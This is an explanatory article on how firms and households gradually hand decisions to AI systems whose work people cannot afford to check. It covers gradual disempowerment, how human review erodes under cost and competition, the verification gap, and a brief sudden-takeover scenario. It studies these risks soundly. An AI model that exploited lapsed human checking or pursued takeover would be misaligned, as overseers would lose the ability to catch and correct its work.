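# How economies hand control to AI systems they cannot fully monitor

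## What it means to hand over control, and where the worry comes from

Companies, public bodies and private individuals now give AI systems work that people used to do, along with many small decisions. Delegation means giving a task, and the choices it involves, to a person or system that acts on one's behalf. The handover is the gradual movement of decisions from people to AI systems through many separate acts of delegation. Some AI safety researchers worry that it could leave people unable to steer the systems they depend on, even if no AI system rebels and nobody intends harm. This worry is older than computers, though most of the research on it is recent.

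### A purchasing department

A manufacturer that buys a few thousand parts a month might start by having an AI system draft its purchase orders, with a clerk reading each one before sending it. The drafts are good, so after some months the firm lets the system approve any order below a certain value, and later it raises the limit. A year on, the system also picks the suppliers. Each step saves money, and the firm takes it only after seeing fair evidence that the system is doing its current job well, so none of the steps is reckless.

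For the firm, controlling its purchasing means that somebody there can set the system's goal, notice when the system departs from it, and correct or stop the system when it does. The firm can lose any one of these abilities while keeping the others.

Suppose the purchasing team reads only a weekly summary. The managers can still change the system's instructions or switch it off, but if it starts to favour a cheap supplier whose parts wear out early, they will find out from customers. At another firm, an auditor spots the same problem in the first week, but the firm can do very little about it because the clerks who knew the other suppliers have left and switching the system off would stop the production line. Managers can also lose the ability to set the goal, which is probably the hardest loss to see from inside. If they take their purchasing strategy from the system's recommendations, they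 may have no view of their own about what the purchasing is for, even if they watch the system closely and can switch it off.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which people failed to notice a problem, at Starbucks in South Korea. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, the company launched a promotion for a tumbler it called a "tank". Many Koreans read the slogan as mockery of the country's democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, a generative AI tool had produced the slogan after someone asked it for a rhyming companion to an existing one. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, none of them flagged the history, and someone reportedly added the slogan afterwards without submitting it for approval. A boycott followed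 and the company fired its chief executive. Starbucks had set the goal and could have rejected the slogan, but nobody with the power to reject it had checked it properly.

### Some terms

Monitoring means watching what a system does while it works, or reading its records afterwards. Verification means establishing that a piece of delegated work is correct and serves its purpose. A firm can easily monitor everything and verify almost nothing, because verification takes far longer. For example, a manager can monitor orders for parts by scrolling through the order log, but verifying them requires opening the crate and measuring the parts against the drawing.

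An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to pursue a goal. A non-agentic system only returns an output for an input, such as a ranking, a score or an edited file. The purchasing system began as non-agentic (a stock list went in, a draft order came out) and became something like an agent once it approved orders and chose suppliers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, covers both kinds in its definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The difference can matter less for control than it seems. If every loan officer follows a credit score, the score in effect determines who gets a loan, even though the software only returns a number.

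Drift is a growing gap between what people meant a system to achieve and what it is achieving. It often starts with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The manufacturer wants reliable parts at a fair price for years to come, but the system goes by this month's price per part. Proxies go wrong with human workers too. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for delivering all their parcels. The company counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the right address, so a driver can scan a parcel, keep it and still get the bonus.

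### From Butler to AI safety

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding, and predicted that they would succeed humanity as masters of the earth. He thought they would not need to fight for that position, because people improve them daily, give them more power to regulate themselves, and spend more and more of their own lives tending them. He wrote that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them". Butler thought people might even be comfortable under the machines, much as horses and dogs are under us. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and argued that anyone who says this is impossible has admitted that the servitude has already begun.

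Much of Butler's letter reads as a joke, and its argument that people are trapped because they cannot give up machines goes too far. A city cannot give up its sewers, but it controls them because it can inspect, repair and reroute them. Still, two of the letter's ideas have lasted. One is that people hand over control in small steps they want to take. The other is that the way to test how far this has gone is to ask whether they could go back.

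Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), returned to Butler's prediction almost a century later. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common view that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course. Checkers programs of the time already learned from past games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

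Wiener's main argument was that machines can act faster than people can understand them. People may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but the understanding can come long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism no longer helps. Wiener explained the danger with a distinction from neurology. Paralysis stops a patient from moving, whereas a patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles but cannot stand up because the brain receives no information about the body's position. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine can have a working off switch but no information about when to use it. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it is running,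 Wiener warned, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

The bottle factory has a bad proxy and no will of its own, so it is closer to the present worry than most stories about robots. But it leaves out the cost of monitoring. Wiener's owner cannot keep up with the machine, while the managers in the purchasing department could read every order but stop because reading costs money.

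That element of choice appears in Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, when Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, a disappointed response to the essay, restates its premise that the human race could permit itself to drift into dependency on machines. The idea came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) points out that the essay's passage on human control of machines is a quotation from him, and that Joy's own main concern was destructive self-replication. The essay brought the idea of drift to a large audience but did little to develop it.

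AI safety researchers have developed this worry further since 2019. That year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* presented control as the problem of getting very capable systems to act reliably on human intentions, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published an essay on how society could gradually lose control. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people could permanently lose influence over society as AI replaces them step by step, without any sudden takeover.

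### Losing control when no machine gains it

Most definitions of "AI loss of control" describe human oversight failing to constrain an AI system, which then does damage. Chin and colleagues instead define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. Under this definition, wanting the sun to rise is not control because it would rise anyway, and winning the lottery once is not control because the winner could not do it reliably.

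On their account, control in this sense has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals, and to change them when circumstances change.
- They need a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over.
- The loop needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.
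- The goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole.

A heating system fails the capacity requirement if its heater is too weak for a blizzard, or if the heater is powerful but its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. The purchasing firm's three abilities correspond to goal-setting, sensing and intervention. Capacity and fit determine whether those abilities are useful in practice.

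If control is about people reaching their goals, then people can lose it without any AI system gaining it. For example, evidence is much easier to fake with AI than to check, so a court that receives enough fake evidence can stop functioning properly without a machine taking it over. Something similar happened at Klarna, a financial technology company. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and resolving routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for its staff. The company shrank its workforce. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and began to hire again. Klarna had let go of people it needed, although the assistant never had any power over the company.

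Delegation is not in itself a loss of control. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time without steering its trucks. Too much control can even make results worse, since a manager who dictates every step to skilled staff may miss a solution they could have found. Control exists at several levels, and a loss at a low level may or may not lead to a loss at higher levels. The *Titanic*, for example, could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but it sank because the iceberg ruptured five.

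By this very broad definition, a deadlocked parliament has lost some control, and so has a driver skidding on a wet road. Chin and colleagues accept this, and note that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. Their framework is good for tracing how control fails, but whether a loss of control in their sense is cause for alarm depends on how severe it is and how long it lasts.

### How this differs from misuse and sudden takeover

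Two other dangers often come up in the same discussions. In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm, for instance to help make a biological weapon. In a sudden takeover, a single highly capable AI system gains power quickly and people cannot stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares both with gradual loss of control on several dimensions.

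| | Misuse (biological and similar weapons) | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Who causes it | People | An AI system | Variable |
| Number of agents | One | One | Many, interacting |
| Path to harm | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Example | Someone releases a weapon and many people die | A superintelligent AI builds weapons and kills everyone | AI displaces human labour and people lose autonomy |

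These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Chin attaches no probabilities to them, but they help show where people could intervene. Developers can try to keep dangerous capabilities away from malicious users, and they can halt work on a model that comes close to automating AI research. Neither measure does much about the slow handover, because it begins with AI systems that do ordinary jobs well, which is what people want from them. Most of the effort therefore has to come later, in how society adopts the systems and supports the people they displace.

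Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a historical precedent. US share indices plunged, wiping out almost $1 trillion in market value, and rebounded, all in under half an hour. One very large sell order and a wave of selling by high-frequency trading algorithms set off the crash. The sudden fall followed a shift to automated trading that had taken years. The precedent is limited because prices recovered and people did not permanently lose their say over the market.

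The three dangers can also reinforce each other. An organisation that has stopped checking its AI systems would be an easier target for someone who wanted to misuse them, and would probably be slower to notice a takeover.

The argument for worrying about the slow handover is that each step leads to the next. Delegation is useful, so people do more of it. Checking takes time and usually finds nothing wrong, so people check less, and the unchecked work drifts from its purpose. Meanwhile, the staff, skills and alternatives that would let people take the work back disappear. People who no longer do the work, check it or have any means of reclaiming it then have less and less influence over what it is for. Any of these steps might not happen in a given case. Klarna, for example, could still return work to people because it could still hire.

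## Why firms and individuals delegate more

Firms and individuals gain from handing a task to an AI system when the system's price plus the expected loss from its mistakes is less than the cost of doing the work themselves. The expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause. The cost of doing the work themselves includes the value of their time and the expected loss from their own mistakes.

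### The cost comparison

Suppose a clerk in the manufacturer's purchasing department earns $40 an hour and spends 12 minutes on each order, which comes to $8. The clerk gets one order in a hundred wrong. An AI system charges 50 cents per order and gets two in a hundred wrong. Which is cheaper depends on how much a wrong order costs the manufacturer.

| Cost of a wrong order | Clerk (1% wrong) | AI system (2% wrong) | Improved AI system (1% wrong) |
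|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $10.00 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| $1,000 | $18.00 | $20.50 | $10.50 |
| $5,000 | $58.00 | $100.50 | $50.50 |

The firm saves money by giving the low-risk orders to the system, even though the system makes twice as many mistakes as the clerk, because the wages saved exceed the extra losses. The dividing line is the saving per order ($7.50) divided by the difference in error rates (1 percentage point), which is $750, so the firm should delegate any order where a mistake would cost less than that. If a new version of the system halves its error rate, the system becomes cheaper for every order in the table. This is roughly why the manufacturer kept raising its approval limit.

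Cutting the system's price from 50 cents to 5 would change much less here, moving the line only from $750 to $795. Price matters more for very small tasks. Sorting an email takes the clerk 15 seconds, or about 17 cents of wages, so paying a system to do it makes sense at 5 cents but not at 50.

The firm can decide about human review in the same way. Suppose a clerk can check one of the system's orders for $2 and catches three-quarters of the mistakes, and each wrong order costs the firm $200. If the system gets 2% of orders wrong, review prevents $3 of losses per order and is worth the $2. At 1%, it prevents only $1.50, so the firm saves money by stopping. The improvement that leads the firm to give the system more orders therefore also leads it to stop reviewing them.

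Prices and error rates are both falling. In November 2026, OpenAI released two models that reached a given score for far less money than Anthropic's models on most of the benchmarks OpenAI chose to show, as the blogger Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. People can use the stronger model for $20 a month, and an additional task within the plan's limits costs nothing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in the company's own coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. Programmers can often tolerate the remaining failures because they can spot a failed attempt and run it again, though the same failure rate would be unacceptable for payroll.

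Anthropic also gives a real example of the comparison. In April 2026 it gave a team of agents the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, after about a week of work. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

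Firms also delegate work that would be too expensive to have people do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on it, so without Claude the errors would have remained. Delegation can therefore grow quickly without taking work from anyone, but nobody at the firm will have ever done that work by hand.

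People have to decide what to delegate based on the error rate they believe a system has. A manager who has seen a system get a hundred orders right in a row has weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems, because a system that gets 1% of orders wrong would do this more than a third of the time. The rate of rare, expensive mistakes is the hardest to estimate. Engineers at Anthropic partly avoided this problem in 2025 by delegating work that was easy to check or had low stakes, though they also delegated work because it was boring.

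### When a competitor stops checking

Competition can push firms to drop review even when it is worth its cost. Suppose two firms use AI to keep the books of small businesses, and each makes $10 million a year after paying $2 million for accountants to review the AI's work. If one firm drops review, it saves the $2 million and can deliver faster, which takes customers worth $3 million in profit from its rival. Its unreviewed mistakes eventually cost $6 million. The firm bears half of that in refunds, and its rival bears the other half because some customers stop trusting outside bookkeepers.

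| Yearly profit | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | A: $10m, B: $10m | A: $4m, B: $12m |
| **Firm A drops review** | A: $12m, B: $4m | A: $6m, B: $6m |

Whatever Firm B does, Firm A makes $2 million more by dropping review. Firm B is in the same position, so both drop it and each ends up with $6 million instead of $10 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The managers can foresee this outcome, but neither firm can do better by keeping review on its own. A rule that made both firms keep their reviewers would leave each $4 million better off.

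The result depends on a few conditions:

- Review has to be worth having. If the mistakes of each firm cost less than the $2 million it spends on review, both firms do better without it and there is no dilemma.
- The mistakes have to fall partly on others, or arrive late. If Firm A had to bear all $6 million itself, dropping review would cut its profit to $9 million, and it would keep its accountants. But if the bill came years later and the managers counted it at half its value, dropping review would look attractive again.
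- Buyers must be unable to see the difference. If customers could tell reviewed books from unreviewed ones and none of them switched, Firm A would again make only $9 million by dropping review.

These conditions hold only in some markets. Inc. Russia reports that when Anthropic interviewed client companies about what was holding back their use of AI, the amount of AI output that people had to check came up 49 times, sceptical customers 13 times and regulators 4 times. These firms therefore seem to have faced little outside pressure to keep checking. Some buyers do notice, though. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 23% of small businesses had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, and that 14% now earn money by fixing AI output.

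The game also treats each firm as a single player, but staff may not delegate as much as managers want. At one of Anthropic's clients, managers hoped AI would let them avoid 90% of their planned hiring for processing applications. They expected two minutes of checking per application to be enough after the automation, but staff continued to spend more than ten.

AI developers describe a similar dilemma about the pace of development. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It points out that a developer that carries on while the others pause could take the lead, and that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Verification is easier for the bookkeepers, since an auditor can find out whether a firm still employs reviewers.

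### Convenience at home

Most people who delegate at home want to save themselves trouble. Unlike firms, households have no competitors to keep up with. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, found that personal matters made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Emotional support, medical questions and investment advice were more common at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

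In most of these conversations, the person gets advice and then decides what to do, but an assistant with access to someone's accounts can act on its own. Inc. Russia reports that non-technical staff at Anthropic already have personal agents that watch their mail and calendars, make to-do lists from their messages and prepare notes for meetings.

At home, someone might first let an assistant read their mail so that it can remind them of bills, and later let it answer routine messages. After a few months without trouble, they might connect it to their bank account so that it can pay the bills too. Each permission removes a chore, but combining them adds risk. An assistant that can only read mail cannot lose money, and one that pays only the bills its owner forwards is fairly safe, but one that pays bills it finds in the mail might pay a fake invoice that the owner never saw.

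This kind of permission also covers future decisions the owner has not thought about. It is probably sensible to let the assistant pay small regular bills and have it ask about everything else. But few people estimate the expected loss before handing over a chore they dislike, and most households have no auditor to do it for them.

### How far delegation had gone by 2026

Many more firms use AI than depend on it. Researchers surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. On average, 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but 89% had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week. Adoption was still rising quickly. In Britain, it went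 from 61% to 71% of firms in under a year, according to Klement's *High hopes*.

Official figures from the same period are much lower. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put the share at 11% when weighted by employment, slightly lower than before. The question is narrow, so a manager may not count an employee who uses a chatbot to write emails. Both surveys are also about a year old, and the field changes quickly.

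A more recent survey shows the same difference between using AI and relying on it. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 56% two years earlier, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. About three-quarters of the users had no formal policy on how employees may use it. Only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The owners had chosen to take a business course, so they may well be keener on new tools than most.

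Delegation is much further along in software. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By August, agents there were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour worked by an employee, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). AI's share of the code is lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) cites about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025, and 29% for Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. But the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026, according to Anthropic.

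The Economic Index also shows people handing over more of each task. When people write a blog post or article with Claude's chat products, the median conversation has 13 rounds. In Claude Code, a tool built for agents, the median session has one human prompt. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat conversations. Most of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so product design can change how much people delegate even if the model doesn't improve.

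For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 US companies that use Claude. Only two had eliminated a role entirely and put someone out of work, but about two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), one interviewee described buying tokens (the units in which AI companies sell usage) instead of hiring. Nine companies had cut outside contractors, and one financial firm let go of well over a hundred abroad. Contractors are vulnerable because a firm has already described their work precisely enough for an outsider to do it, and an AI system can use the same description.

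Anthropic also linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they use it. Around half thought AI could already do at least 30% of their work tasks on its own, according to the breakdown in The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. Over a third expected that it could do most or nearly all of them within a year. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. Beginners may have simpler tasks, or they may know less about what can go wrong, in which case the people most willing to delegate are also the least able to judge how often AI makes mistakes.

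Anthropic sells the systems it is measuring here and has an interest in showing that people rely on them. Its samples are also skewed toward people and firms that do. The survey left out infrequent users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. The company interviews left out firms that had tried Claude and stopped using it, as TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* points out. These studies are good evidence of what heavy users do, but little evidence of what the typical firm does.

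### The case for a slow handover

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on what the models can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. They want institutions to reform so that such steps take less time.

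Safety concerns also delay adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), and argue that adoption lags well behind invention, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that failed in hospitals. The loss from a mistake in such work is so large that people keep the task even when the AI's error rate is low.

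Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It took 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next and asked models for a better step. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But when Anthropic repeated the test on moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

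A few tasks that AI can't speed up can limit how much faster the whole job gets done, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of a job ten times as fast and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole job gets done about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would be only five times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

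Failed attempts reduce the gains further. Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. Anthropic (2026) then measured how often Claude succeeded at real tasks in November 2025. Allowing for failures lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and allowing for tasks that AI cannot speed up lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports. iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding* attributes the first reduction to the work of validating output, handling errors and redoing tasks. Newer models fail less often, so that reduction has probably shrunk. Better models do less to shrink the second, because people still have to do the tasks that AI cannot speed up.

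The two sides make different predictions for the next few years. Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI development is largely automated while people set the direction and judge the results, and in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, most firms will have access to very capable systems long before they reorganise around them, and the gains will come slowly and unevenly. The executives in the four-country survey were closer to this view. They expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over three years and reduce employment by 0.7%, and 60% of them expected no effect on productivity. So far, the evidence fits the slower prediction in most of the economy and the faster one in software.

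A slow handover would give people more time to notice and fix problems. But the people who check the work are often the bottleneck that slows the handover, and once AI has sped up everything around them, a firm has more to gain from removing that bottleneck than from any other change. One company that Anthropic interviewed tried to double the output of its expert reviewers by automating part of the approval process. The reviewers resisted, and the company's leaders considered offering them gift cards to comply, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*.

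## Why checking falls behind the work

An AI system can write a report in a minute that takes an expert an afternoon to check. If a newer model writes it in ten seconds, the expert still needs the afternoon. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) built an economic model around this gap between writing and checking in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the supply of human verification, more than the supply of intelligence, will limit how much useful work an economy gets out of AI.

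### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The model gives every task a cost to automate:

> cost to automate = information the task requires ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

Available knowledge includes public information and a firm's private information, such as its past orders. Planning a business strategy requires far more information than filling in a form, so it costs more to automate. But doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating either task.

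Every task also has a cost to verify:

> cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ reviewer's experience

A computer can reject faulty code in milliseconds, but an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn the result. The formula includes the whole wait in the cost of a check because the reviewer remains responsible for the result until it is known. Experience lowers this cost because experienced reviewers can often predict a result without waiting for it, but it also raises their wages. A reviewer with twice the experience and three times the wage costs one and a half times as much per check.

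The core of the argument is that computing power appears only in the first formula. As computers improve, AI can affordably do more tasks than before, but the number people can affordably verify doesn't rise. Catalini and colleagues add that experts who check AI output leave records of their judgement, which firms can use to automate still more work. They also expect verification to get worse as firms stop training beginners.

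Counting the whole wait as time spent checking probably overstates the work involved. An engineer who approves a supplier whose bolts might wear out in three years does plenty of other work in the meantime. But the firm carries the risk for the whole three years, and a faster AI system doesn't shorten the wait to find out whether the bolts last.

### Four zones of work

In the model, a task is worth automating if AI can do it for less than a person's wage. It is worth verifying if the check costs less than the verification budget, the most anyone would pay for that check. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, of which 60 are worth automating, 50 are worth verifying, and 35 are both.

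| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone: 35 tasks, such as routine orders | Runaway Risk Zone: 25 tasks, such as long-term maintenance plans |
| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human Artisan Zone: 15 tasks, such as repairing a leaking pipe | Pure Tacit Zone: 25 tasks, such as choosing what a laboratory should study for the next decade |

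The zone names come from the paper, and the numbers and examples are only illustrations. The first popular AI products were mostly in the Safe Industrial Zone, because people can judge a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. Agents that work longer on more important tasks move into the Runaway Risk Zone.

The verification gap, which the paper calls the measurability gap, is the number of tasks AI can do affordably minus the number people can afford to verify. Here that is 60 minus 50, or 10 tasks. The verifiable share is the share of all tasks that meet both conditions, which is 35%. A firm would probably care more about the share of the AI's work it can verify, which is 35 of 60 tasks, or 58%.

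In this example the gap understates the problem. AI can cheaply do 25 tasks that nobody can afford to verify, but the gap is only 10 because it subtracts the 15 tasks in the Human Artisan Zone. Being able to check a plumber's repair doesn't make an unverified maintenance plan any safer. The two numbers converge as AI gets cheaper. If AI could affordably do all 100 tasks and people could still afford to verify only 50, the gap and the number of unverified tasks would both be 50.

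The model also assumes that unverified AI work adds nothing useful to the economy, uses up resources and creates risk. This is too strong, since nobody reviews the manufacturer's low-value orders and the right parts still arrive most of the time. The assumption is more reasonable for work in which mistakes are expensive and stay hidden for years.

### When a firm gains from unchecked work

Competition led the two bookkeeping firms to drop a review that was worth its cost. In the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm can have a reason to skip verification even without a competitor, because it costs too much.

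Suppose an engineering firm writes maintenance plans for bridges. An engineer can write a plan for $10,000. An AI system can write one for $500, but to verify it properly, an engineer would have to redo most of the analysis, which would cost another $10,000. If nobody verifies the plan, its mistakes will cost an average of $15,000 over the life of the bridge. The firm will pay $3,000 of that, and the towns and drivers that use the bridge will pay the rest. For simplicity, assume that engineers make no mistakes.

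| | Cost to the firm | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer writes the plan | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| AI writes it, engineer verifies it | $10,500 | $0 | $10,500 |
| AI writes it, nobody verifies it | $3,500 | $12,000 | $15,500 |

The firm saves $6,500 by using the unverified plan, and everyone else loses $12,000. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and Catalini and colleagues call this one a "Trojan Horse" externality because the plan looks like useful work when it arrives. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would have an engineer write the plan. Some proposals on liability and insurance aim to make firms pay in this way.

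Something similar can happen inside a firm. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's account of "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to produce more and don't tell their managers. The employee gets the credit for the extra output, while the firm bears the risk of mistakes in work it doesn't know it should check.

### Work that machines can check

The model's main assumption is that human time limits verification, but for some kinds of work, machines can do most of the checking quickly. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a mathematical proof against the rules of logic. Finding a proof can take years, but once it is written in the checker's language, the program can often check it in minutes, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Tests do a similar job for code. A programmer specifies what the code should return for certain inputs, and a computer can then run thousands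 of these tests after every change.

Catalini and colleagues count a check as part of doing the work once a machine can do it. Their example is a unit test, which tests one small piece of a program. Under this definition, human time will always limit verification, because the word covers only the checks that machines can't do. But we can't tell from this definition how much checking will be left for people, or whether the amount will grow.

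People still have to decide whether a machine is checking the right thing. Suppose a firm wants a program that sorts its customers by name, and asks for a formal proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every customer would pass, because an empty list is in alphabetical order. The firm must also require that the output contain the same customers as the original list. Somebody has to notice the missing requirement, but only once. The computer can then check every later version of the program, which takes much less human time than reading each one.

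Machine checking works best when people can say precisely what counts as correct. A computer can check that a payslip adds up, but not whether a manager made an unwritten promise of overtime. AI may help turn vague requirements into tests, which would make more work easy to check. The verification gap could therefore shrink in software even as the amount of code grows. It seems more likely to widen in work such as hiring, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was good.

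### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic's study of its workforce describes a company where AI systems write more than the staff can read. Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, data on AI use, productivity figures, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in March 2026, agents at the company worked more hours than people for the first time. That total included agents that run on their own and interactive agents, which employees direct. In August, interactive agents alone worked six hours for every employee hour, and 19 for every employee hour in the research organisations.

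*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates how long employees would need to read everything their interactive agents wrote in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and three words for every four tokens of output. Non-technical staff as a whole would need about half the working week. Employees in marketing and communications would need 12 hours, those in legal, policy and trust 26, and those in finance and accounting 43. In engineering and research, each person would have about 6.4 million words to read, which would take 424 hours, though a week has only 168.

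These figures don't show how much people read. They may overstate the problem, since agents probably write a lot that nobody needs to see, such as abandoned drafts. But they may also understate it, because verifying a document takes more than reading it. Someone who reads a contract at 250 words a minute will probably miss a clause that conflicts with another one 20 pages earlier.

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. An idle agent costs very little compared with an idle employee, and as Hochstein points out, the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The demands on people's attention are harder to dismiss. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently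 as if they had cut a finger. Because the requests all seem equally urgent, somebody has to look at all of them to find out which matter.

Employees responded by spending more time managing agents and building tools to keep track of them, which the study calls meta-work. This work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% among infrastructure staff. In an April survey, 20% of employees said their work had changed from doing tasks to "managing Claudes", according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

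In return, the number of code changes per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. Lawyers each processed 3.1 times as many contracts, and accounts staff 1.4 times as many invoices. The researchers also followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who didn't, and found that the adopters' output rose sharply after they started using them. But Financial Express notes that engineers who choose to adopt agents may already be more productive or have bigger projects.

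The researchers found no significant difference between code by AI and code by people in how often somebody later deleted it, removed it because of a bug or reversed the change. This is evidence against the idea that quality must collapse when people can't read everything. However, these measures only count faults that somebody has found, so they would miss a rise in unnoticed faults. Code is also unusually easy to test, so the result may not hold for contracts.

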